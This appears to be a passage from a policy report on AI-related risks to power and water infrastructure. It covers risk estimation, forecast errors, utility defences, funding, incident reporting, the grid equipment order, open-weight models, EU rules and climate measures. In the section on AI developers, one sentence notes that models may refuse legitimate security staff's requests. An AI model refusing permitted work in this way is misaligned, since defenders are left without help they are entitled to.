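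0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one chance in 1,000 a year

If all three numbers are three times too low, the true answer is 27 times higher (3 × 3 × 3), or about 1 in 37, and if all three are three times too high, it is about 1 in 27,000. Independent errors tend to partly cancel out, so if each is typically threefold, the answer is typically off by a factor of about seven. The error can still reach 27-fold if the same mistake, such as underestimating AI, affects all three numbers.

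Multiplying best guesses also tends to underestimate the average. If each factor is equally likely to be three times its guess or a third of it, each factor averages 1.67 times its guess, and the product averages 4.6 times the original answer, or about 1 in 220.

Forecasters must also estimate each factor assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A group skilled enough to take over dozens of sites is probably better than most at stopping repairs. If its chance of keeping the power off is 30% rather than 5%, the answer rises to 6 in 1,000.

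The largest error in a risk estimate may come from pathways to harm that nobody has listed. If ten independent pathways each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing harm a year and the analysis includes only three, the estimate will be about 0.3% a year when the real risk is about 1%. Leaving out a pathway can only lower the total, so a careful estimate based on a few known pathways is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

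AI may help estimate some of these numbers. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about future events. It is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions, like the second and third steps in the chain.

### Capability tests and acceptable risk

Established industries set limits on harm itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. The range in the blackout example, from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37, includes the British limit, so the calculation could not show whether a similar limit had been met.

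AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which replace the probability of harm with a test score. This avoids guessing at probabilities, but the score doesn't account for who might misuse the model or how well their targets are defended. The same model could be a serious danger to an unprotected water utility and a minor one to a well-defended grid. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to tie such criteria to actual harm.

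Another problem is that many developers measure a new model's marginal risk against a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each new model adds 10% to the risk and its developer considers that acceptable, the risk after ten models will be 2.6 times its original level. Using a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in a particular year, would reveal the cumulative increase.

### What recent forecasts imply for thresholds

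*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts of test scores were higher than most people's, but still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
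|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

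The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of around 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. Most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were close, but that forecasters underestimated performance on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that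 figure to about 75%.

Capability forecasts therefore seem to need more correction than forecasts of social effects. Hacking is one of the areas where surprises matter most, because a threshold is useful only if the safeguards are ready before models reach it. For example, a dangerous level of hacking skill might be four doublings away, and the safeguards might take two years to build. With a doubling every 8 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025, models would reach that level in 32 months, 8 months after the safeguards were ready. With a doubling every 4.7 months, the institute's estimate from early 2026, they would reach it in about 19 months, 5 months before the safeguards were ready.

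Developers can reduce this problem by setting a warning level below the dangerous level. If a model's ability doubles every 4.7 months and they test every six months, ability can grow 2.4-fold between tests, so the dangerous level needs to be at least 2.4 times the warning level. They should also start work on safeguards when a model reaches the warning level rather than on a date taken from a forecast.

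### What near misses can reveal

Disasters usually require several safeguards to fail, and partial failures are much more common. Suppose a grid has 200 disturbances a year and three safeguards, which fail in 10%, 5% and 2% of the cases that reach them. About one disturbance a year gets past the first two safeguards, and about one every 50 years gets past all three. After a decade, the operator would probably have about ten near misses to study and no disaster.

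Near misses also reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to model. In July 2024, the loss of 1,500 MW of data centre demand in Virginia caused no blackout, but it showed that many sites could disconnect together. Two years later, 3,800 MW of data centre demand disconnected together.

Near misses provide much less evidence about the last safeguard. If it worked in ten out of ten near misses, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. Staff may also take each success as proof that the system is safe, even though the success was partly luck.

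The number of reported failures also depends on who reports. Companies have reasons to hide embarrassing failures, so a rise in reports may mean only that they have become more honest. Legal reporting duties can help, but investigators still need enough technical detail to work out which safeguards failed.

### Horizon scanning and crisis exercises

Horizon scanning looks for risks that nobody has listed yet. The 24 categories in the MIT survey came from a large project of this kind, which condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications. None of the 24 definitions mentions data centres disturbing a power grid. The project collected existing lists, most of which concentrate on what AI systems and their users do. Grid engineers and insurers might have noticed this gap.

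A scan also cannot show how likely a risk is, since a topic may appear often only because it is fashionable. Its results are most useful as inputs to threat models, which can show whether a suggested harm is physically possible.

Crisis exercises test how well an organisation would respond to an emergency, without estimating how likely the emergency is. Organisers might tell a utility's managers that several cities have lost power, that mobile phones will fail in four hours and that their AI supplier is offline. The managers then decide what to do. They may find that nobody on shift has the authority to disconnect customers, or that too few staff can run the pumps by hand. These problems are worth fixing whether the chance of the emergency is 1% or 0.01%.

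However, the organisers can only test what they imagine, and participants who know the date can prepare. If the exercise ends conveniently, for example with power returning after six hours, it will not show what happens when backup fuel runs out. A good performance shows that the team can handle one version of an emergency when everyone is ready for it.

### Do numbers help or mislead?

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that words such as "unlikely" hide disagreement. Two experts can both call an attack unlikely when one means 20% and the other means 0.1%. Numbers also let people check forecasts afterwards, as Todd did, and compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit.

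Critics reply that a number can look like a measurement when it is only a guess. Carlini asked people questions about AI and had them answer with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question, many of the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and much of the harm is hard to quantify.

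The MIT survey's estimate of a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, and co-author Neil Thompson said that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. That is a strong argument for action if the 10% is roughly right. But engineers can base much of a reactor's safety case on tests of its parts, while the survey averages personal judgements. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

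When deciding whether to take a precaution, such as one that would halve the chance of a $100 billion blackout, a reasonable test is whether the decision would change within the plausible range of estimates.

| Chance of the blackout per year | Value of the precaution per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 27,000 | $1.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million |
| 1 in 37 | $1.35 billion |

A precaution that costs $1 million a year is worth buying in every row, and one that costs $2 billion isn't worth buying in any, so even a very rough number is enough to decide these cases. At $20 million a year, the answer depends on which row is right, and a confident claim based on the middle row would be misleading. The critics are right about such cases, but the better response is to publish the whole range rather than avoid numbers.

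### Which methods suit gradual harms?

Most of these methods are designed for discrete events, so they are poorly suited to climate change caused by AI, which has no single event. Emissions have no near misses to study, and capability tests do not measure them. Estimating a chain of probabilities is also a poor fit, because the emissions are already happening and the uncertainty is about their size.

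Measurement and scenarios work better. Analysts can project electricity use and carbon intensity under different assumptions, then compare the projections with new data each year. The comparison takes time to become informative. If data centre electricity use grew by 17% a year instead of the 14% in the IEA's projection, the difference would be only about 15 TWh after one year, which could be smaller than the uncertainty about AI companies' consumption. After three years, it would be almost 60 TWh.

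Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, which climate planners already use, as a method for decisions that cannot wait. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and prefer one that performs acceptably in most of them, even if it is not the best in any. A government choosing how to power new data centres could test gas, nuclear and renewable plans against both a boom and a slump in AI demand, without having to agree on how likely either is.

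Threat models and horizon scanning are still useful for indirect effects, such as cheaper oil, which electricity records do not show. Expert elicitation could also help, with separate questions about the harm caused by a given date and the harm felt by then. Chin's historical comparison for environmental harm shows why the difference matters. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners might destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the treaty to phase them out 13 years later.

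## Preparing infrastructure, institutions and rules

Infrastructure operators can take many precautions without a reliable estimate of how likely an AI-assisted attack is, because the same steps also limit damage from storms, software faults and supplier failures. Governments and AI developers have a harder choice, because some of their measures are worthwhile only if AI develops in a particular way.

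### What operators can do

*America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026) describes an attack that disrupted a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, in July 2026. City crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes. Braham has only about 1,800 people, so even a small utility can recover quickly.

| Measure | Route to harm it blocks | Main cost | Evidence |
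|---|---|---|---|
| Taking controllers off the public internet | Remote attacks on exposed equipment | Staff time and less remote access | Most victims of the summer 2026 water attacks had exposed controllers |
| Separating OT from office networks | Attacks that start in the office network | Network equipment and upkeep | The Monterrey intruder failed to cross into the control network |
| Manual operation and clean backups | Attacks, AI errors and supplier outages | Training and staff | Recovery in Braham |
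| Mechanical protection | Commands that would destroy equipment | Often small | Long use against accidents, but little data on attacks |
| Spare transformers | Long blackouts after equipment damage | Millions of dollars each | New ones take two to three years to arrive |
| Restart drills | Slow recovery from a total blackout | Staff and plant time | Portugal's black-start plants failed at first in 2025 |

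In August, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued a warning about Siemens controllers and advised owners to begin with an inventory, because a contractor may have connected a controller to the internet without the owner realising. The agencies said owners should then install security updates, block access from the internet and put a buffer network between the office and the plant. A one-way gateway can send readings out of the plant without letting commands in.

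Suppose that disconnecting controllers blocks 90% of attempts and a separate control network blocks 80%. If the two defences fail independently, only 2% of attempts would get through. But a contractor's stolen login might bypass both, so the agencies also want a second proof of identity for all remote access.

Manual operation is becoming harder to rely on. The security specialist Joshua Corman told Congress in *Research-Driven Resilience* (2026) that some new water equipment does not work without an internet connection and that some may have no manual backup. He also cited a survey in which 57% of water operators expected to retire within ten years.

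Corman's own project, UnDisruptable27, assumes that a foreign military will get into some control systems and tries to limit what it can do there. One of its tools is a mechanical pressure arrestor, which works like a circuit breaker for pipes and has no network connection to attack. The project concentrates on towns with hospitals, because most hospitals can operate for only two to four hours without water. It plans to work with about a dozen communities and was midway through its pilots in May 2026, so it has no measured results yet. Engineers do already use pressure arrestors in other settings.

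Utilities that share spare transformers need to buy fewer of them. If each of 20 utilities has a 5% chance of losing a large transformer during the time it takes to get a new one, a shared stock of three would be enough about 98% of the time, compared with 20 if each utility bought its own spare. But this calculation assumes independent failures. An attack that destroyed one transformer at each of ten utilities would leave seven of them waiting for replacements. A pool sized for ordinary breakdowns is therefore weak protection against the first of GovAI's two routes to a $100 billion blackout, in which attackers damage equipment that takes a long time to repair.

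### Why small water utilities lag

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer but together supply only 7% of customers. Each small system has few customers to share the cost of a security specialist, and federal law does not require these systems to assess their risks. Only about 420 systems belong to the sector's main body for sharing threat information, according to Corman. FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) attributes the low membership to fees.

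Dividing the proposed federal budgets equally among all community systems shows how little money is involved.

| Proposal | Per year | Per system |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cybersecurity budget for 2027 | $19.1 million | $390 |
| Resilience programme in the Senate's water bill | $25 million | $510 |
| Water Cyber Shield Act | $600 million | $12,100 |

The first figure comes from ClearanceJobs (2026), which reports that the White House also proposed cutting the EPA's total budget by 52%. The second comes from WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026), and that money would also have to cover natural hazards. Only the third would make much difference to a typical utility, and even $12,100 pays for only about a month of a specialist's time at $150,000 a year.

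It therefore makes more sense for small utilities to share specialists. The US Department of Agriculture tested this in a year-long pilot that ended in 2025 and included 24 full assessments and nearly 300 direct contacts. FDD reports that utilities were most willing to take part when the help was in person and in plain language. This is evidence that utilities will accept help, but not that the help prevented any attacks. A six-month pilot in Texas called Project Watershed 250 began on 31 August 2026. It gives utilities free security and AI tools, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026).

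Franklin Kramer and two co-authors argue in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, October 2026) that such efforts do not address the underlying causes. Under their five-part plan, the federal government would support stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones.

That division fits the figures well. Small utilities are easier to attack, but most of the possible harm is at the large ones. Fewer than 10% of community systems supply 84% of customers, so $600 million spent only on those would come to at least $121,000 each. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 large systems and found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97, which serve about 26.6 million people. On average, each of the 97 supplies about 150 times as many people as Braham does.

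### Binding rules for water systems

Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, write an emergency plan and certify to the EPA that they have done so. The law does not set a security standard they have to meet. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but withdrew the instruction seven months later after a legal challenge.

The U.S. Senate's *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* would set cybersecurity requirements for drinking water and wastewater systems. Willson (2026) reports in *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that Republicans and the water industry have long fought binding standards. The industry would prefer to write the standards itself under EPA oversight, much as NERC does for the power grid with federal approval.

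The Congressional Research Service notes that power grids are connected, so one company's weakness can black out its neighbours, while an attack on a water system usually stays local. That weakens the case for identical national rules, though a single large water system can serve millions of people. The Service also warns that a central collection of utilities' security assessments would itself be a valuable target.

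CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* argues for enforceable minimum standards, because operators already have good guidance but nothing makes them follow it. Enforcement would also need money. In 2024, more than 70% of the water systems the EPA had inspected since September 2023 were violating existing basic requirements. That share may be high because inspectors chose systems they already suspected, but a stricter rule would probably do little for utilities that cannot meet the current one.

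### Who should pay?

A town's water customers pay to defend its water system, but much of the benefit goes to others, such as the regional hospital or the armed forces. Corman argues that this makes it hard for a utility to justify spending on national security. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) has asked Congress for federal funding and for rules that account for each system's size.

Federal money may reward utilities that neglected cheap precautions. Attaching conditions to it would help, but federal funding bills rarely require cybersecurity for the infrastructure they pay for, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity*.

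Spending of $12,100 a year would come to about $7 per person in Braham but $121 per person in a village of 100. Customers of large and medium-sized systems could reasonably pay for their own basic protection. Federal money could then go mainly to the smallest systems and to protection against foreign militaries.

### Incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting duties were still not in force in November 2026. Once they are, covered operators will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect,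 CISA can require reports only from federal civilian agencies.

Operators complained that the proposed rule was too broad and duplicated other duties. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that the government had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

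Reporting an attack can stop later ones. If an operation needs hidden access to 100 sites, a single victim that reports its discovery can expose the rest. CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline is short enough for a campaign that takes months to prepare, but too long for attacks like those on PHP, which spread soon after the fixes came out. CIRCIA also covers only cyber incidents, so it would not require reports of a sudden disconnection of data centres or a bad AI forecast.

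A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily share information about threats. Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew it for ten years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

### The emergency order on grid equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed the order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, it bans future imports and installations of foreign equipment that the energy secretary judges too risky. It also requires the secretary to identify risky equipment already on the grid and recommend isolating, monitoring or replacing it. The order covers transformers, large generators, control systems, batteries and inverters, and the detailed rules are due by 24 December, according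 to Conventus Law.

The order could prevent harm from secret access built into equipment and from a flaw shared by many devices from one maker. It applies only to suppliers with ties to any of 24 countries. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, notes that apart from China, few of these countries normally supply the power industry.

The bulk-power system executive order would have done little about the attacks of summer 2026, which mostly hit water systems that the order does not cover. The attackers also exploited poor protection rather than secret access. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) explains that the order also excludes local distribution networks and lines below 69 kilovolts. Many of the small batteries and solar installations that one company can control as a group connect at those lower voltages.

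Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the order's cost. Utilities may have to replace working equipment, according to Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment*. They would probably try to recover the money from customers. Manufacturers also want to know how the rules will treat software whose country of origin is unclear, Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*. With fewer permitted suppliers, transformers could take even longer to arrive, making it harder for utilities to build up the spares that shorten a blackout. It is often better to isolate or monitor a suspect device first and replace it when it wears out.

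### Running the response to a large attack

In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber imagines an attack in 2030 that cuts power, phones and payments across the country. CISA would coordinate the civilian response, but it has no clear authority to direct other parts of the government. The group that would bring the agencies together is an informal forum.

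Faulhaber proposes a physical operations centre, because digital communications might fail in such an attack. CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies and state and local governments would have staff there. He also wants a lead agency with more authority, free threat information for small companies and closer work with foreign partners. He calls for more exercises with the companies that own most infrastructure. CISA already runs a large exercise, Cyber Storm, every two years.

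The planned operations centre could not prevent a collapse like Spain's, which took 27 seconds, but it could shorten the emergency by deciding over the following days which region gets the spare transformers and repair crews. It would also need a way to reach utilities after mobile networks fail, such as satellite phones that both sides have tested. Faulhaber gives no cost for the centre.

Staffing may be a more immediate limit. In September 2026, CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies but was close to filling them, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

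### What AI developers can do

Developers can give defenders a new model before attackers get it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered more than 150 companies and the US government $100 million in credits to use Claude Mythos to find flaws in their own software. According to Corman, none of the first participants made industrial control systems. He adds that many of the flaws may be in free software components that makers of these systems have built into their products without keeping a list. If a component's developer fixed a flaw, it would still remain in products that contain the old version, including thousands of pumps.

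Faulhaber criticises Anthropic for keeping private most of the flaws that Mythos found, which leaves other networks open to attack. But publishing a flaw before a fix exists would help attackers more than defenders, and the PHP case shows that even publishing the fix starts a race between attackers exploiting the flaw and owners installing the fix. Where owners can rarely update equipment, disconnecting it may be the best use of an early warning.

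Monitoring for misuse also has a mixed record. In 2025, Anthropic identified a state-sponsored group that was using its coding agent, but only once the group had gone after about thirty targets. The Monterrey intruder was using Claude within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Monitoring can shorten a campaign and produce evidence about who is responsible. However, it reduces users' privacy somewhat, and it is difficult because defenders and attackers often ask a model the same questions.

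Capability thresholds work only if the safeguards they require are ready in time. These safeguards can also hinder legitimate security staff, because models may refuse their requests.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Risto Uuk and another group of colleagues, surveyed 76 experts on 27 such measures in 2024, before models could complete long attacks by themselves. The experts rated three highest across the risk areas: incident reports and the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. These ratings were opinions about what would work, and many of the measures had hardly any track record at the time.

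### The dispute over open-weight models

None of these safeguards works well once a developer has published a model's weights, so critics of open release want developers to withhold the weights of models with dangerous hacking skills.

Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders need them too. A utility can run one inside its own network without sending plant data to an outside company. It would also keep its model if a supplier or government cut off access to hosted ones, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Reflection AI, an American developer of such models, is among the companies helping Texas utilities in Project Watershed 250.

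AISI estimated in July that open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to catch up with frontier models, and much depends on how defenders use that time. A bank can update its software within those months, but a water utility with 20-year-old controllers often cannot. Restricting one country's models would achieve little if another country published equally capable ones, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The case for restricting a particular model is strongest when it is clearly better at attacks than anything already available for download. Operators should still plan for attackers to have such a model within a year.

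### The EU's duties for AI models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

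The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. It covers attacks on infrastructure, because its definition of cyber offence includes large-scale attacks on critical systems. Environmental harm is not one of its four named risks. Companies that sign are supposed to consider other dangers to infrastructure and harm to the environment when they look for further systemic risks, but the Code leaves much of that judgement to them.

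The duties fall on the model's developer, so they are poorly suited to harm that starts elsewhere. A data centre operator whose site disconnects from the grid has no duty under this part of the Act, and neither does a utility that relies on a bad forecast. Another part of the Act sets rules for AI used as a safety component in power, water and gas supply. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

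### Climate policy

Energy disclosure is the cheapest climate measure, though it cuts no emissions by itself. The EU's AI Act makes developers document each model's energy use, but they give the figure to regulators rather than the public. A separate EU law requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use. Disclosure would replace some of the guesswork in the IEA's projections, especially if companies reported hourly use and the output of their own gas turbines.

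The effect of clean-power requirements depends on whether companies must match their electricity use over a whole year or hour by hour. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts and buys enough solar power to match its use over the year. If solar covers its needs for 40% of the hours, other power stations must supply it for the rest. The surplus solar power at midday still cuts emissions if it replaces gas elsewhere on the grid, but it does little where midday power is already mostly solar. Hourly matching avoids this problem but costs more, because the company has to pay for batteries or steady sources such as nuclear power.

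A carbon price works through the choice of power station. In the earlier example, an existing gas plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour to run and clean power costs $50. Gas emits about 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the price needed to close the gap is:

($50 − $35) ÷ 0.45 = $33 per tonne

At a carbon price of $100 per tonne, the operator of a 1,000-megawatt data centre running constantly on gas would pay $394 million a year. That would be a strong reason to buy clean power, but it would rarely stop the project, because such a site costs tens of billions of dollars to build.

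Governments could also require an assessment of AI's effects before an organisation deploys it. This could identify indirect effects that data centre rules do not cover, such as AI making oil cheaper to extract. It would work better for a particular use than for a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot foresee what every customer will do. There is little evidence so far that such assessments change decisions.

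The main objection to AI-specific climate rules is that general policy does more to cut emissions. The IEA projected in 2026 that data centres would emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Eliminating all of that would achieve as much as cutting the world's current 41.6 billion tonnes by 0.8%. A general carbon price also covers emissions from the extra oil, travel and manufacturing that AI may cause. Rules for one industry in one place can also move it elsewhere. New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium on very large data centres in July 2026, which may just move some projects to states with dirtier power.

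This objection is right about the size of the effect. But the United States has no national carbon price, and developers are now choosing power stations that may run for 30 years. Where general policy is missing, a clean-power condition on new grid connections is a reasonable substitute.

### Which measures depend on a forecast?

Many measures available to operators are worth their cost even if they reduce risk only slightly. Suppose disconnecting a controller costs $5,000 and gives ten years of protection against an outage that would cost $200,000. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that outage by 0.25 percentage points a year. Disconnecting exposed equipment was probably worthwhile even before AI made attacks easier.

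| Worth doing whatever AI does | Depends on a forecast |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting exposed controllers | Withholding the weights of a capable model |
| Manual operation, backups and restart drills | Spare transformers for a coordinated national attack |
| Incident reporting | Replacing working grid equipment early |
| Ride-through rules for large data centres | New power stations built only for data centres |
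| Carbon pricing | Limits on AI's total electricity use |

Ride-through rules belong on the left because the data centres that caused the Virginia events already exist. Carbon pricing also belongs there because it charges for AI's emissions, however large they turn out to be.

Governments can often take the measures on the right in stages. They can buy ten spare transformers before deciding whether to buy a hundred, or limit a model's release to vetted users for six months and then review the evidence. New power supply is harder to stage because plants take years to build. If a utility builds for a data centre that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for the unused plant. Requiring a large deposit with each connection request would discourage speculative requests, like many of those in Texas. It would also make the company, which knows its own plans best, pay for a wrong forecast.
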